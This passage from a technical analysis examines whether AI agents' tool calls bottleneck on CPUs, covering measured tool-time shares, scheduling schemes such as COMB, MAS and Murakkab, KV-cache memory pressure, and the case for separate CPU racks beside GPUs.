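A coding agent spent 43.8%, 64.7% and 78.7% of its time running commands and Python programs on three sets of problems. A math agent waited 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for an online calculator, compared with about one second for the model's first response. For a web agent, either searching (up to 4.2 seconds) or summarizing the pages (up to 3.5 seconds) could take more than half of the total time. A chemistry assistant searched scientific papers for 4 to 10 seconds and then waited 5.6 to 7.6 seconds for GPT-4 to write its final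 answer.

In the revised version, retrieval takes up to 89% of the time, almost the same as before, although the team cut the document collection to 115 gigabytes. The chemistry tools take 85 to 88%, up from roughly a third to a half in the first version for the same kind of agent. A faster model could explain most of that increase, even if the searches took as long as before.

The retrieval result also depends on the search method. The agent compared each question with every passage in the collection, whereas many search systems use an approximate index that skips most of them. Raj and colleagues chose the exhaustive method because an earlier study found that it led to more accurate answers. The CPU share would probably be much lower with an approximate index.

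Hong Wang works at Intel, and Ritik Raj did this research during an internship there. Intel sells server CPUs, so it benefits from the finding that CPUs slow agents down. The timings are plausible, and later studies with other sponsors also find long tool times. The first version's description of all this time as tool processing on CPUs is more questionable, because the calculator, web search and scientific databases are remote services, and the agent's own CPU does little while it waits for them.

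### Why does a faster GPU make the CPU's share larger?

If an agent runs its tools and its model in turn, the tools' share of the time is

tool time ÷ (tool time + model time).

A faster GPU shortens only the time spent waiting for the model, so the tools' share of the total time rises even though they do the same work. Suppose an agent spends 6 seconds running tests and 6 seconds waiting for the model, which puts the tools' share at 50%. With a GPU three times as fast, the wait drops to 2 seconds and the tools' share rises to 6 ÷ 8 = 75%.

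Whether the operator now needs more CPU cores depends on how it uses the time saved. If it serves the same number of tasks per hour, it needs no more cores, because each task still involves the same tests. If it keeps the same number of agents running nonstop, each finishes a task in 8 seconds instead of 12, so the agents complete 50% more tasks and need 50% more CPU capacity.

In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) at Korea University and Microsoft Research Asia measured how a model's speed affects the CPU load from agents' tools. They recorded a model's answers, then replayed them at full, half and one-third speed while the agents ran their tools for real. When a group of coding agents shared two cores, the tools hit their CPU limit in 41% of scheduling periods when the model was slow and in 78% when it ran at full speed. More of the agents' test runs overlapped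 when the answers came faster.

Extra cores therefore helped more when the model was fast. Going from two cores to eight made the coding agents 1.88 times as fast when the model ran at full speed, but only 1.09 times as fast when it ran at a third of that speed. An operator that upgrades its GPUs may no longer have ample CPU capacity.

### COMB and MAS

Collisions also limit how many agents one server can handle. When Raj and colleagues doubled a batch of coding requests from 64 to 128, the average model call on the H200 took only 6% longer, but the average command on the Grace CPU beside it took 94% longer. The larger batch therefore barely increased the CPU's throughput. Commands on the Intel CPU slowed less, taking 53% longer.

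The revised paper proposes two scheduling methods in response. CPU-Aware Overlapped Micro-Batching (COMB) splits a large batch of requests into smaller ones, so that the CPU never runs many more tools at once than it has cores. The GPU can then work on one small batch while the CPU works on the next. If requests arrive continuously, the scheduler caps the number in progress.

The team tested the cap with the web agent on the Grace machine. The baseline allowed 256 requests in progress, the number that suited the GPU best, and COMB allowed 64. With 13 new requests arriving each second, the median request finished 2.9 times as fast under COMB once admitted, or 1.6 times as fast including the wait for admission. The server also completed 1.7 times as many requests. A tighter cap of 48 sped up admitted requests further but left more requests waiting for admission.

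COMB's gains were less consistent for a single batch of 128 requests. Splitting the web agent's batch in two made the median request 1.65 times as fast on the Grace machine, but the last requests finished later. For the coding agent, whose CPU stage had not completely saturated, simple splitting increased the 90th-percentile time (within which 90% of requests finish) by about 40% on both machines. Overlapping the two halves recovered much of that loss on the Intel machine.

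Mixed Agentic Scheduling (MAS) is for services that receive both tool-heavy and model-only requests. The baseline handled requests first come, first served, with up to 224 in progress at once. MAS kept the same total but reserved 64 places for tool-heavy requests and 128 for model-only ones, leaving 32 open to either. With an even mix of the two on the Intel machine, the median request finished 1.62 times as fast on average as it did under the baseline.

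The less common kind of request benefited most because it no longer queued behind the other kind. On a third machine, with only 16 CPU cores, a quarter of requests needed just the model, and those finished up to 10.1 times as fast at the median. But the machine completed at most 6% more requests overall, so MAS mainly changed which requests had to wait.

Both methods ran on unchanged hardware, with the tools on the CPU beside the GPU. So an operator can get part of the benefit of better CPU management from software, before it buys a rack of CPUs. (The 2025 version had earlier forms of the two methods, called CGAM and MAWS, and gave their median speedups as up to 2.1 and 1.41 times over running all the requests in parallel.)

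### Measurements of complete agents

Most of the five agents that Raj and colleagues tested are simple by current standards. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026) tests three popular open-source agents: OpenHands, Hermes and OpenClaw. The team built Aries, a measurement system that follows an agent across its model, orchestration software and sandbox, and ran the agents on software repairs, command-line tasks and research questions. The model ran on a 96-core server with one Nvidia H100 GPU.

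Tools took between 13% and 48% of the total time, and orchestration took up to another 9%. At the top of that range, everything outside the model took about as long as the model. Aries also found that the sandboxes' CPUs were idle more than 80% of the time, with sharp bursts of activity during tool calls. Data from about 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform had the same spiky pattern. Aries has authors from AMD, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Ant Group, and the first three sell CPUs or time on them.

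Chang and colleagues compared a broader set of ten applications, including document search, office assistants and automated research. In five of them, tools and other work outside the model took the most time or tied with the model for the most. The model took the most time in the other five, so the headline figure of 90% doesn't apply to every application.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. *AgentCgroup* (2026) times coding agents from when the system starts creating their sandbox. Starting the container and the agent takes 31 to 48% of the total, tools take 13 to 24%, and the model takes 40 to 45%. Without the start-up time, the tools' share rises to 20 to 35%. Start-up happens outside the GPU, but operators can remove much of it from the user's wait by keeping sandboxes ready.

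How an agent's time is divided also depends on the software around the model. *AgentLens* ran ten agent frameworks, which are ready-made packages for building agents, on the same 11 coding tasks. Waiting for the remote model took from about 47% of the time in Agno to 78% in Swarm, and running tools took 22 to 43%.

The frameworks placed very different loads on the CPU, even for the same task. MetaGPT, which divides a job among several simulated roles, started a median of 117 programs per tool call, while CAMEL started three. Failed tool calls added to the load. MetaGPT had a median of 118 per run, and SWE-agent had about 180. A failed software package installation used about 0.8 seconds of CPU time, almost as much as the one second used by a successful one.

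In *AgentLens*, the choice of framework explains about half of the variation in memory use, and the task explains only a few percent. The framework explains about a quarter of the variation in CPU time, and most of the rest comes from differences between runs that neither the framework nor the task accounts for. The paper concludes that the framework is the main source of variation in resource use, which is true of memory but not of CPU time. An operator can therefore plan memory around a framework with some confidence, but has to measure CPU use over many runs.

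### Which properties of a CPU shorten tool time?

*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, from Brown University, found that raising a processor's clock speed shortens tool time far less than it would if tools were pure computation, in which case doubling the clock speed would roughly halve the time. The study replays recorded model responses for 39 command-line tasks on an Intel desktop processor, changes one property of the processor at a time, and subtracts the model's time from the total.

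Clock speed had the largest effect. Raising it from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, an increase of 120%, made a single agent's median task 1.15 times as fast. Going from one core to four helped by less than 5%, and going from four to eight made almost no difference. Doubling the speed of main memory changed the median by about 1%. Quadrupling the speed of the uncore, the parts that connect the cores to one another and to memory, helped by at most 5%.

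The small gain from clock speed gives a rough idea of how much of the time was computation. Suppose a share *p* of the time shrinks in proportion to clock speed and the rest stays fixed. At 2.2 times the clock speed, the task takes (1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 2.2 of its original time. A speedup of 1.154 means that this equals 1 ÷ 1.154, which gives

*p* ≈ 0.24.

So only about a quarter of the typical task's time outside the model behaved like computation that a faster core can speed up. The rest presumably went on things like disks, downloads and memory. This estimate is crude, but it is consistent with the idle sandboxes Park and colleagues found.

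Clock speed mattered more on busier machines. With eight agents on eight cores, the same increase in clock speed made tasks 1.34 times as fast, which puts *p* at just under a half. A faster uncore also began to help, by up to 15%. The agents slowed one another down even though each had its own core, and the median task ran at only 83 to 86% of the speed of one agent on one core.

Choi and colleagues found much larger gains from extra cores, because they tested a stream of requests instead of one agent at a time. When document-retrieval requests arrived every two seconds, they finished 13 times as fast on eight cores as on two. Four times as many cores can't do the work 13 times as fast, so most of the gain must have come from clearing the queue of searches that two cores couldn't keep up with. Web search gained only 4% from the same six extra cores.

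For a rack like Helion, these results favor many cores over very fast ones. According to the Brown study, Intel's 64-core server chip of the same generation reaches 3.9 gigahertz, against 4.2 for the 8-core version. A 7% lower clock speed would slow each agent only slightly, while the extra cores would let many more agents run without queuing. But the experiments ran at most eight agents, on a desktop chip, and 256 cores sharing a server's memory may interfere with one another more.

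### Waiting takes time but hardly any CPU

An operator deciding how many cores to buy needs to measure CPU-seconds, because elapsed time doesn't show how much work the cores do. One CPU-second is one core working for one second. A test suite that keeps four cores busy for 10 seconds uses 40 CPU-seconds. A request to a slow website may also take 10 seconds, but use only a few hundredths of a CPU-second to send the request and read the reply.

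Choi and colleagues measured both tool time and CPU use for the same requests. Their document-retrieval agents spent 62% of their time on local tools and averaged 0.86 of a core over the whole request. Coding agents spent 39% of their time on tools but averaged only 0.22 of a core. Web search agents had some of the longest tasks in the study but the lowest CPU use, averaging 0.14 of a core, because they spent nearly half their time waiting for other companies' servers.

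CPU demand was more uneven than these averages suggest. Retrieval needed one or two cores at its peak, depending on how many searches the agent launched at once, and that peak barely changed from one request to the next. In software repair, the peak varied widely because every project has its own tests.

*AgentLens* provides a rough check on the coding figure. In most frameworks, the median tool call used slightly more than one core while it ran. Tools took 22 to 43% of the time, which suggests an average of perhaps 0.2 to 0.6 of a core. The estimate is loose because the median gives a three-millisecond text search the same weight as a four-second installation.

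An agent with very light tools can need far less. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, studied customer-service agents on an AWS platform that hosts agents. At each step, an agent waited a median of 2.7 seconds for the model, and its orchestration software then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. If *N* conversations are in progress, *w* is the wait and *c* is the computing time, the average number of busy cores is

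*N* × *c* ÷ (*w* + *c*).

For 1,000 conversations, the result is about 2 to 15 cores. Sreenivasa checked this by running up to 400 simulated sessions at once on a desktop computer, and the scaled-up result fell within that range. The figure covers only orchestration, so an agent that compiles code would need much more.

The study also found that a step run after a realistic wait used 1.9 to 4.7 times as much CPU time as the same step run immediately after another. Sreenivasa suspects that the idle processor had slowed its clock and lost the data in its fast local memory. Benchmarks that run steps back to back, as many do to save time, would therefore lead an operator to buy too few cores.

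The table brings the main results together, with the hardware behind each.

| Source | Workload | Hardware | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, 2025 version | Document retrieval | 48-core Intel CPU, B200 GPU | Tools' share of elapsed time | 84.5–90.6% |
| Raj and colleagues, 2025 version | Coding | 48-core Intel CPU, B200 GPU | Tools' share of elapsed time | 43.8–78.7% |
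| Raj and colleagues, 2026 version | Document retrieval | 64-core Intel CPU with RTX 6000 Pro; 72-core Grace CPU with H200 | Tools' share of elapsed time | up to 89% |
| Raj and colleagues, 2026 version | Chemistry research | As above | Tools' share of elapsed time | 85–88% |
| Park and colleagues | Coding, command-line tasks, research | 96-core server, H100 GPU | Tools' share of elapsed time | 13–48% |
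| *AgentLens* | Coding, ten frameworks | Intel server with 256 threads, remote model | Tools' share of elapsed time | 22–43% |
| Choi and colleagues | Document retrieval | 24 virtual AMD cores, remote model | Tools' share of elapsed time; average CPU use | 62%; 0.86 cores |
| Choi and colleagues | Web search | As above | Tools' share of elapsed time; average CPU use | 10.5%; 0.14 cores |
| Choi and colleagues | Coding | As above | Tools' share of elapsed time; average CPU use | 39%; 0.22 cores |
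| Sreenivasa | Customer service | AWS agent platform, remote model | Orchestration's computing time as a share of elapsed time | 0.2–1.5% |
| *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* | Command-line tasks, one agent | Intel desktop CPU, eight cores | Speedup outside the model from 120% more clock speed | 1.15 times |

### How many cores does that mean?

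Average CPU use leads directly to a number of cores, and the earlier formula for the GPU-to-CPU ratio can now use measured CPU use and waiting times. Let *a* be the average number of cores that one active agent uses, *m* the share of time it waits for the model and *b* the number of agents that one GPU can answer at once. Leaving aside spare capacity for bursts,

CPU cores per GPU = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

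Suppose again that one GPU can answer 32 agents at once. Choi and colleagues' coding agents waited for the model about 61% of the time, so they would need 0.22 × 32 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 12 cores per GPU. Web search agents would need about 11. Document retrieval agents would need about 72, because they use more CPU and leave the GPU free most of the time.

On these figures, the host CPUs in a Helios rack, assuming 24 cores per GPU, could run the coding and web search tools with about half their cores left to feed the GPUs. They would fall far short of what the retrieval needs. The case for a separate CPU rack therefore looks much stronger for agents that rely on this kind of retrieval than for coding or web search agents, even when both spend a large share of their time on tools.

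The number of agents per GPU is the weakest part of this estimate. In one test by Park and colleagues, an H100 handled a median of 22 requests at once, because the agents' long histories filled its memory. A GPU with more memory could serve more agents, and at 64 per GPU the coding tools alone would use nearly all 24 cores. A larger model spread over several GPUs would reduce the number of agents per GPU.

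The spare capacity for bursts can be modest if enough agents share the same machines, since their bursts rarely coincide. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the system that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to run sandboxes for training and testing its agents. One installation has about 30,000 CPU cores and holds up to 380,000 live sandboxes, or almost 13 per core. This works because most sandboxes are waiting for a model to respond at any given moment.

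At DeepSeek's density, a full Helion rack with 32,768 cores could hold about 415,000 sandboxes. The earlier estimate, which reserved two cores for each sandbox, gave 16,384. The 25-fold difference comes entirely from whether the operator reserves cores or shares them. But DeepSeek's jobs are for training and evaluation, and a company whose customers are waiting for answers may want to run fewer sandboxes per core.

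Memory could run out long before the cores do. An idle sandbox needs almost no CPU time, but it still has to keep its files and running programs. DeepSeek's installation has about 250 terabytes of memory, or roughly 0.66 gigabytes for each sandbox at the peak. A Helion rack with 415,000 similar sandboxes would need about 270 terabytes of memory. Some agents use far more than the average. Chang and colleagues measured a peak of 28 gigabytes in a single session.

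### The share of cost is smaller again

Tools can take half of an agent's time but account for little of its cost. Sreenivasa calculates from published prices that hosting the customer-service agents costs a few percent of what the model's tokens cost. Sreenivasa works for AWS, which operates the platform, but did the study independently.

Cloud customers may also pay for idle CPUs. Park and colleagues applied AWS's prices to their recorded tool calls and compared keeping a sandbox running with shutting it down after every call. Shutting it down cut the charge for running time by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring its contents each time brought the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on.

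The CPU's share of energy use depends heavily on the task. Raj and colleagues measured the energy that each chip in the Grace machine used above its idle level. The CPU accounted for 61% of this energy in document retrieval. In coding, it accounted for 10 to 16% with up to eight requests at once and 33% with 128. These shares leave out idle power, about 140 watts for each of the two chips, so they understate the energy used by a CPU that spends most of its day waiting.

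## Would separation raise GPU utilization?

Moving agents' tools to separate CPUs raises GPU utilization if a shortage of host cores was limiting the GPUs. But GPUs also sit idle when too few agents are active, and they repeat earlier computation when paused agents' KV caches no longer fit in GPU memory. Separate CPUs do little about either problem. No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of separation directly, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on studies of the individual causes.

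### Stranded capacity

A GPU server has a fixed number of host cores, but the amount of tool work depends on the agents. If the tools need more cores than the server has, agents take longer to return with their next prompts and the GPUs run short of work. If the tools need fewer, some cores sit idle. Either way, the operator has stranded capacity, meaning processors left unused because the resource they are paired with has run out.

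Let *H* be the number of host cores, *c* the core-seconds of tool work that follow each model call, and *G* the model calls per second that the GPUs could serve. At full speed the GPUs create *c* × *G* core-seconds of tool work every second, so the tools need *c* × *G* cores. With only *H* cores, the tools can keep up with *H* ÷ *c* calls per second. The highest GPU utilization that the host cores allow, as a share of the calls the GPUs could serve, is therefore

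min(1, *H* ÷ (*c* × *G*)).

Take an invented server with 128 host cores and GPUs that could serve 20 calls per second.

| Tool work per model call | Cores needed at full GPU speed | Highest possible GPU utilization | Idle host cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 core-seconds | 0.8 | 100% | 127 |
| 2 core-seconds | 40 | 100% | 88 |
| 6.4 core-seconds | 128 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 core-seconds | 200 | 64% | 0 |

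The top row uses the upper end of Sreenivasa's estimate for customer-service agents. Orchestrating these agents takes so little computing that host cores would never limit the GPUs.

Suppose an operator has two of these servers, one with agents that need 10 core-seconds per call and one with agents that need 2. The GPUs average at most 82% utilization, while 88 cores sit idle in the second server. If both groups of agents could use all 256 cores, they would need 240, and every GPU could run at full speed. A shared pool of CPUs would make this possible. A better scheduler could do the same without a new rack by running half of each group on each server, so that each server needs 120 cores.

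Separate CPUs have a clearer advantage when every server is short of cores. Two servers full of the heavier agents would need 400 cores but have only 256 between them, so rearranging those cores would not be enough. With a separate pool, the operator can add the missing 144 cores without buying any GPUs.

When tools are light, separation increases the waste. At 2 core-seconds per call, moving the tools out would raise the number of host cores without tool work from 88 to all 128. The operator would benefit only if it also bought GPU servers with smaller CPUs.

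A pool also averages out bursts. Suppose that tool demand on each of ten servers averages 80 cores, with a standard deviation of 24. An operator who wants two standard deviations of headroom needs 80 + 2 × 24 = 128 cores per server, or 1,280 in total. If the servers' bursts are independent, the standard deviation of the combined demand grows only with the square root of the number of servers, so a shared pool needs

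10 × 80 + 2 × 24 × √10 ≈ 952 cores,

about a quarter fewer.

Independence is a strong assumption, because requests for sandboxes can arrive at the same time. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that runs sandboxes for Amazon's agent training. Requests for new sandboxes averaged 1.8 per second over one set of training runs, but reached 132 in a single second when two runs started together. Huang and colleagues report that one job at DeepSeek may request 32,000 sandboxes. Requests from agents that serve unrelated customers should coincide less often, though they would still cluster in working hours.

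To handle such peaks, DeepSeek's system sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines when its own CPU pool is more than 80% utilized. An operator whose tools already run apart from the GPUs can do this, but one who runs them on host CPUs would have to build that separation first.

CPU pools also leave capacity unused. Each of Amazon's sandboxes normally reserves two virtual cores and 8 gibibytes (GiB) of memory, and one type of CPU server has enough cores for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. Those 21 reserve 42 of the server's 96 virtual cores, and the other 54 can't be used for another sandbox because too little memory is left.

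### Tools compete with the software that feeds the GPUs

The formula makes co-location look better than it is, because some host cores have to keep the GPUs supplied with work. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when those cores run short. The tests ran models on four or eight GPUs with varying numbers of CPU cores, and timed how long a new request waited for its first token while other requests loaded the system. With one more core than GPUs, the wait was 1.47 to 7.11 times as long as with ample cores. Some of the systems with too few cores exceeded the 200-second limit and returned nothing.

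Agents make this shortage worse. After a tool call, the GPU can reuse most of its stored computation, but the CPU must still convert the entire history into tokens again before the serving system can look for stored computation that matches. For long histories in large batches, that conversion took up to about 80% of the time to the first token.

A CPU that falls behind can also stall GPUs that already have work. When several GPUs share a model, they must exchange results at many points and wait for the slowest. In one test, cutting the CPU allocation from 32 cores to 6 changed the duration of the GPUs' computing steps by less than 1%, but made the exchanges take 3.47 times as long on average. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts that waiting as activity. With 6 cores, most of the GPU activity it reported was waiting, so an operator could relieve the CPU shortage, serve far more requests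 and see little change in the reported utilization.

Chung and colleagues ran no agent tools on these machines, and they still found that having fewer than four to eight host cores per GPU can slow inference. If the invented server has eight GPUs, the operator should reserve 32 to 64 of its 128 cores for them. At 10 core-seconds per call, the remaining cores would limit GPU utilization to between 32% and 48%, down from 64%.

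The same correction applies to the earlier estimates, which used Choi and colleagues' measurements and assumed that each GPU answers 32 agents at once. Coding tools would need about 92 cores for eight GPUs. There are just enough cores if the operator reserves four per GPU, but reserving eight would limit GPU utilization to about 69%. Retrieval tools would need about 576 cores and would limit utilization to between 11% and 17%. Separation could therefore raise utilization a great deal for heavy retrieval, while the gain for coding could be anywhere from zero to substantial.

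Operators can reduce CPU contention without adding a separate rack. *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference in Single-GPU LLM Serving* (2026) compares four ways to protect the serving software from other programs on the same machine, including giving it real-time priority and confining the other programs to the processor socket farther from the GPU. These measures stop tools from interrupting the serving software, but they don't add cores. An operator who needs more cores can also buy a GPU server that has them. Chung and colleagues estimate that 16 more virtual cores would add about 1.5% to the price of renting an eight-GPU server.

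### Another agent can use the GPU

The main objection to AMD's argument is that a GPU can serve other agents while one agent's tools run. Batching makes this efficient. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request. With batching, the GPU reads the weights once to generate the next token for every request in the batch. Adding another agent therefore adds little time until the GPU runs out of memory or arithmetic capacity.

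The less time agents spend on model calls, the more of them it takes to fill a GPU. If the GPU can answer *b* agents at once and each agent spends a share *m* of its time on model calls, filling it takes about *b* ÷ *m* active agents. A GPU that can answer 32 at once needs 53 coding agents if they spend 61% of their time on model calls, and 320 agents if they spend only 10%.

Research on training agents shows how much throughput this can recover. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks with real tools and learns from the results. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports that letting more of the waiting attempts run at once on a software-engineering workload raised output from 147 to 410 tokens per second, at which point the GPU was full. *VenusRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reserved a place in the batch for each agent even while its tools ran, so only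 76.5% of the 64 places were active on average. Both papers treat the idle time as a scheduling problem.

The objection doesn't account for limited CPU capacity. Batching gives the GPUs other work while some agents wait for their tools, but it adds no cores. On the hypothetical server with 10 core-seconds per call, the tools can complete only 12.8 rounds per second, however many agents are active. Extra agents would wait for cores, and GPU utilization would still be at most 64%. The objection therefore refutes the claim that GPUs idle because tools are slow, but not the narrower claim that they idle when the host CPUs are saturated.

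The argument for separation also assumes there are enough agents to keep the GPU busy. A company with 20 active coding agents and a GPU that could answer 32 at once would have about 12 agents waiting for the model at any moment. If a separate CPU rack ran the tools twice as fast, that number would rise to about 15. Even if the tools ran instantly, it could not exceed 20. Such a company would gain more by sharing the GPU with other users or renting less of it.

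### Paused agents fill the GPU's memory

More agents also add more KV caches, which occupy GPU memory even while the agents' tools run. *TripleKV* (2026) reports caches of up to 8 GiB per agent in its tests. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, or about 74.5 GiB, so nine 8 GiB caches would nearly fill it even without the model's weights.

Once that memory runs short, the GPU has to recompute discarded caches, as Wang and colleagues found. *CONCUR* (2026) explains how one recomputation can lead to another. The GPU needs memory to rebuild a returning agent's cache, so the serving system discards the cache that has gone unused for longest, which usually belongs to another paused agent. The GPU must later rebuild that one too. With many agents, this cycle, known as thrashing, can make throughput collapse.

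*ThunderAgent* (2026) found that thrashing made requests take up to 7.14 times as long for coding agents on 16 H100s. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their training system, where cache memory stayed nearly full but held few of the returning agents' tokens. They also note that keeping more agents in progress to fill idle places in the batch makes the problem worse. An operator can therefore fill idle GPU time with more agents only until the memory runs out.

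Keeping every cache in GPU memory also has a drawback, because idle agents then take up memory that active ones could use, as *Idleness is Relative* (2026) points out. Systems can instead move caches to the host's memory and load them back later, but that takes time. In *TripleKV*'s tests, up to 14 agents were ready to continue at busy moments, and 54 to 74% of them were waiting for their caches to load.

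Separation would do little directly about this problem, because the cache stays in GPU memory wherever the tool runs. If the host CPUs are overloaded, though, separation could speed up the tools and so reduce the time each cache sits idle. Moving the sandboxes out would also free host memory, where the serving system could store caches displaced from the GPU. At Amazon's reservation of 8 GiB each, a hundred sandboxes take up 800 GiB.

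### KV caches in Microsoft 365

The best evidence on the scale of the memory problem comes from *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 applications, recorded in mid-2026. Its main case is Deep Research, an agent that answers a question through a long series of model calls and searches of a company's documents. The Deep Research data cover eight days, 691,293 sessions and 17 million calls.

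The records give the number of tokens in each call but not the size of its cache, since Microsoft keeps its models' designs confidential. The researchers used the published design of Llama-2-70B as a stand-in. That model has 80 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. One token therefore takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

On this assumption, the median Deep Research session needed 25.7 GiB of cache at its largest, and one session in a hundred needed more than 81.6 GiB, which is more than an H100 holds. Keeping the caches of all live sessions would have taken 501.8 terabytes at the peak, or the entire memory of about 6,300 H100s. A model with half as much cache per token would halve these figures.

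The model was working on a session for only 5.6% of the time that the session's cache would have occupied memory. Waits between a finished answer and the user's next message made up 7% of all gaps but 92.6% of the idle time. Within a single answer, where the agent runs its tools, the median gap was 7.5 seconds. So faster tools on a separate rack would barely change how long these caches sit idle.

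Simple rules for discarding idle caches freed much of the memory. The researchers replayed the recorded calls under different rules and counted how often the GPU would have needed to recompute a session's whole context. Discarding any cache that had been idle for an hour cut peak memory use from 501.8 to 140.8 terabytes and raised the share of calls that needed this recomputation only from 4.07% to 4.53%. Discarding caches after one idle minute raised that share to 14.1%.

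Results were much worse when memory was scarce. The researchers replayed the busiest hour with a tenth of the memory the caches would have filled. Discarding the least recently used sessions forced 62.9% of calls to recompute their context. Even a policy with perfect knowledge of the future left 31.1% of calls recomputing. Compressing displaced caches to a quarter of their size and keeping them in the same memory cut the figure to 13.6%, and moving the compressed copies to an equal amount of host memory cut it to 9.46%. The replay didn't count the time needed to compress or move caches, so a real system would gain less, but the result supports the idea that spare host memory is valuable.

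Routing also affected how much context the GPUs could reuse. They could reuse an average of 88.9% when consecutive calls stayed on the same deployment (one running copy of a model service), but only 29.0% when the same model answered from another deployment in the region. Other differences between the calls may explain part of this gap. Still, an operator whose CPU rack sends calls to many GPU systems could lose more from poor routing than it gains from extra cores.

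Arya and colleagues' results concern memory and suggest that many of the gains for agents like Deep Research lie in how the serving system manages its caches. They did not measure GPU utilization or compare places to run tools.

### How much does scheduling save on its own?

Murakkab, a system from MIT and Microsoft, reduces the number of GPUs that agents need without moving their tools to separate racks. Chaudhry, Choukse and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Murakkab*, a paper at OSDI, a leading computer systems conference. Developers describe the steps of a job, and Murakkab chooses the model, settings and hardware for each step. Every hour it solves an optimization problem to find the cheapest or lowest-energy arrangement that meets users' targets for accuracy and speed.

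The team tested Murakkab on writing code and answering questions about videos. No public record of real agent traffic existed, so they used the arrival times of ordinary chat and coding requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud over 24 hours in May 2024. They compared Murakkab with a hand-configured setup of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents.

| Arrangement | GPUs | Energy (MWh) | Cost |
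|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, fixed allocation | 2,568 | 82.1 | $211,700 |
| LangGraph with automatic scaling | 2,472 | 80.6 | $112,300 |
| Murakkab, each kind of request optimized alone | 1,164 | 27.7 | $57,200 |
| Murakkab, all requests optimized together | 912 | 22.1 | $47,200 |

The drop from 2,568 GPUs to 912 overstates the effect of scheduling, because Murakkab also reduces the GPUs' work by switching to models that need less compute and changing settings such as how many video frames to examine. The step from 1,164 to 912, a 21.6% reduction, is closest to the effect of sharing alone. It comes from letting requests that peak at different times use the same copies of a model. If the total work stayed the same, each GPU did about 28% more of it. But the joint plan may have chosen different models for some requests, which would change the amount of work.

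One of the team's smaller examples counts against separation. A job had to check a student's program from a video within 30 seconds. It used six GPUs when speech recognition and object detection each had their own, and the host CPUs were mostly idle. Moving both tasks to the host CPUs cut this to four GPUs, but the job missed its deadline because object detection overloaded the processor. Murakkab moved only speech recognition and met the deadline with five GPUs. This saving requires host CPUs with spare cores.

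Raj and colleagues' COMB and MAS, described earlier, also sped up agents on unchanged hardware. An operator should therefore compare separate racks with a well-scheduled GPU server, because almost any change will look good against a badly scheduled one.

### Has anyone measured it?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of GPU utilization with tools running on the host CPUs and on separate CPUs, using the same agents, models and GPUs. The closest figures come from training and reflect other changes besides moving the tools.

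*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest increase in GPU utilization. It describes a system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which agents' tools already run on CPU clusters. A separate language model scores each finished attempt. When that model had its own GPUs, they were busy only 6% of the time. Moving the scoring to a shared service that adds and removes GPUs on demand raised that to 88%. The same principle underlies the stranded-capacity argument, but the work that moved was a GPU job, and the figures cover only the GPUs used for scoring.

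Gao and colleagues also show that GPUs can still wait for a separate CPU cluster. A training step normally took 366 seconds. In about one step in ten, sandboxes failed to start in time, and those steps averaged 513 seconds. Many sandboxes downloading their files at once clogged the network, and starting them overloaded the CPU servers. Much of RollArt's design is meant to keep such delays from holding up the other agents.

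*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports a comparison that looks more like the one AMD needs. GPU utilization averaged 93.2% in its training system and 45.2% in veRL, a widely used alternative. The paper attributes the difference to letting generation and training run without waiting for each other and to better handling of memory between them, and does not credit a separate CPU rack.

High GPU utilization may not mean faster results. Zhang and colleagues point out that a training step needs complete groups of attempts at the same task. A scheduler that keeps every GPU busy can spread work over so many groups that few finish, which slows training. Similarly, a company serving customers could keep its GPUs busy while customers wait longer for each answer.

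Amazon and DeepSeek both run their sandboxes on separate CPU servers, which shows that separation works at scale. It is weaker evidence that separation raises GPU utilization, because both companies have other reasons for it. Huang and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's design keeps the untrusted code its agents write away from its GPU servers, and preserves an agent's files when another job takes over its GPUs. Neither company has published results for the same agents on host CPUs.

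A fair test would have to replay identical work, because agents take different steps each time. Wang and colleagues ran identical requests twice, and the second run had 65% less queueing and finished requests 25% sooner on average. An operator who ran live agents once before and once after installing a CPU rack could see a change of that size and wrongly credit the hardware.

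## What would separation demand of the network?

The text that agents exchange with their models is a light load for a modern network within one data center. The analysts' warning applies most strongly when large stored state, such as a KV cache, has to move, when thousands of agents send or fetch data at once, or when the CPUs are far from the GPUs.

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry each second, and latency is the time even a tiny message takes to arrive. Moving a large file quickly requires high bandwidth, while an agent that makes hundreds of short calls in a row needs low latency. Reliability needs separate attention, because neither helps an agent whose connection breaks halfway through a task.

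### Most of what agents send is text

The agent fixing the date-of-birth bug would keep the project's files and compiled programs in its sandbox on the CPU rack. The GPUs would receive only what the orchestration software copies into a prompt, such as an error message. In Alibaba's training system, one exchange between an agent and its environment typically carries a few kilobytes to a few megabytes, according to Gao and colleagues.

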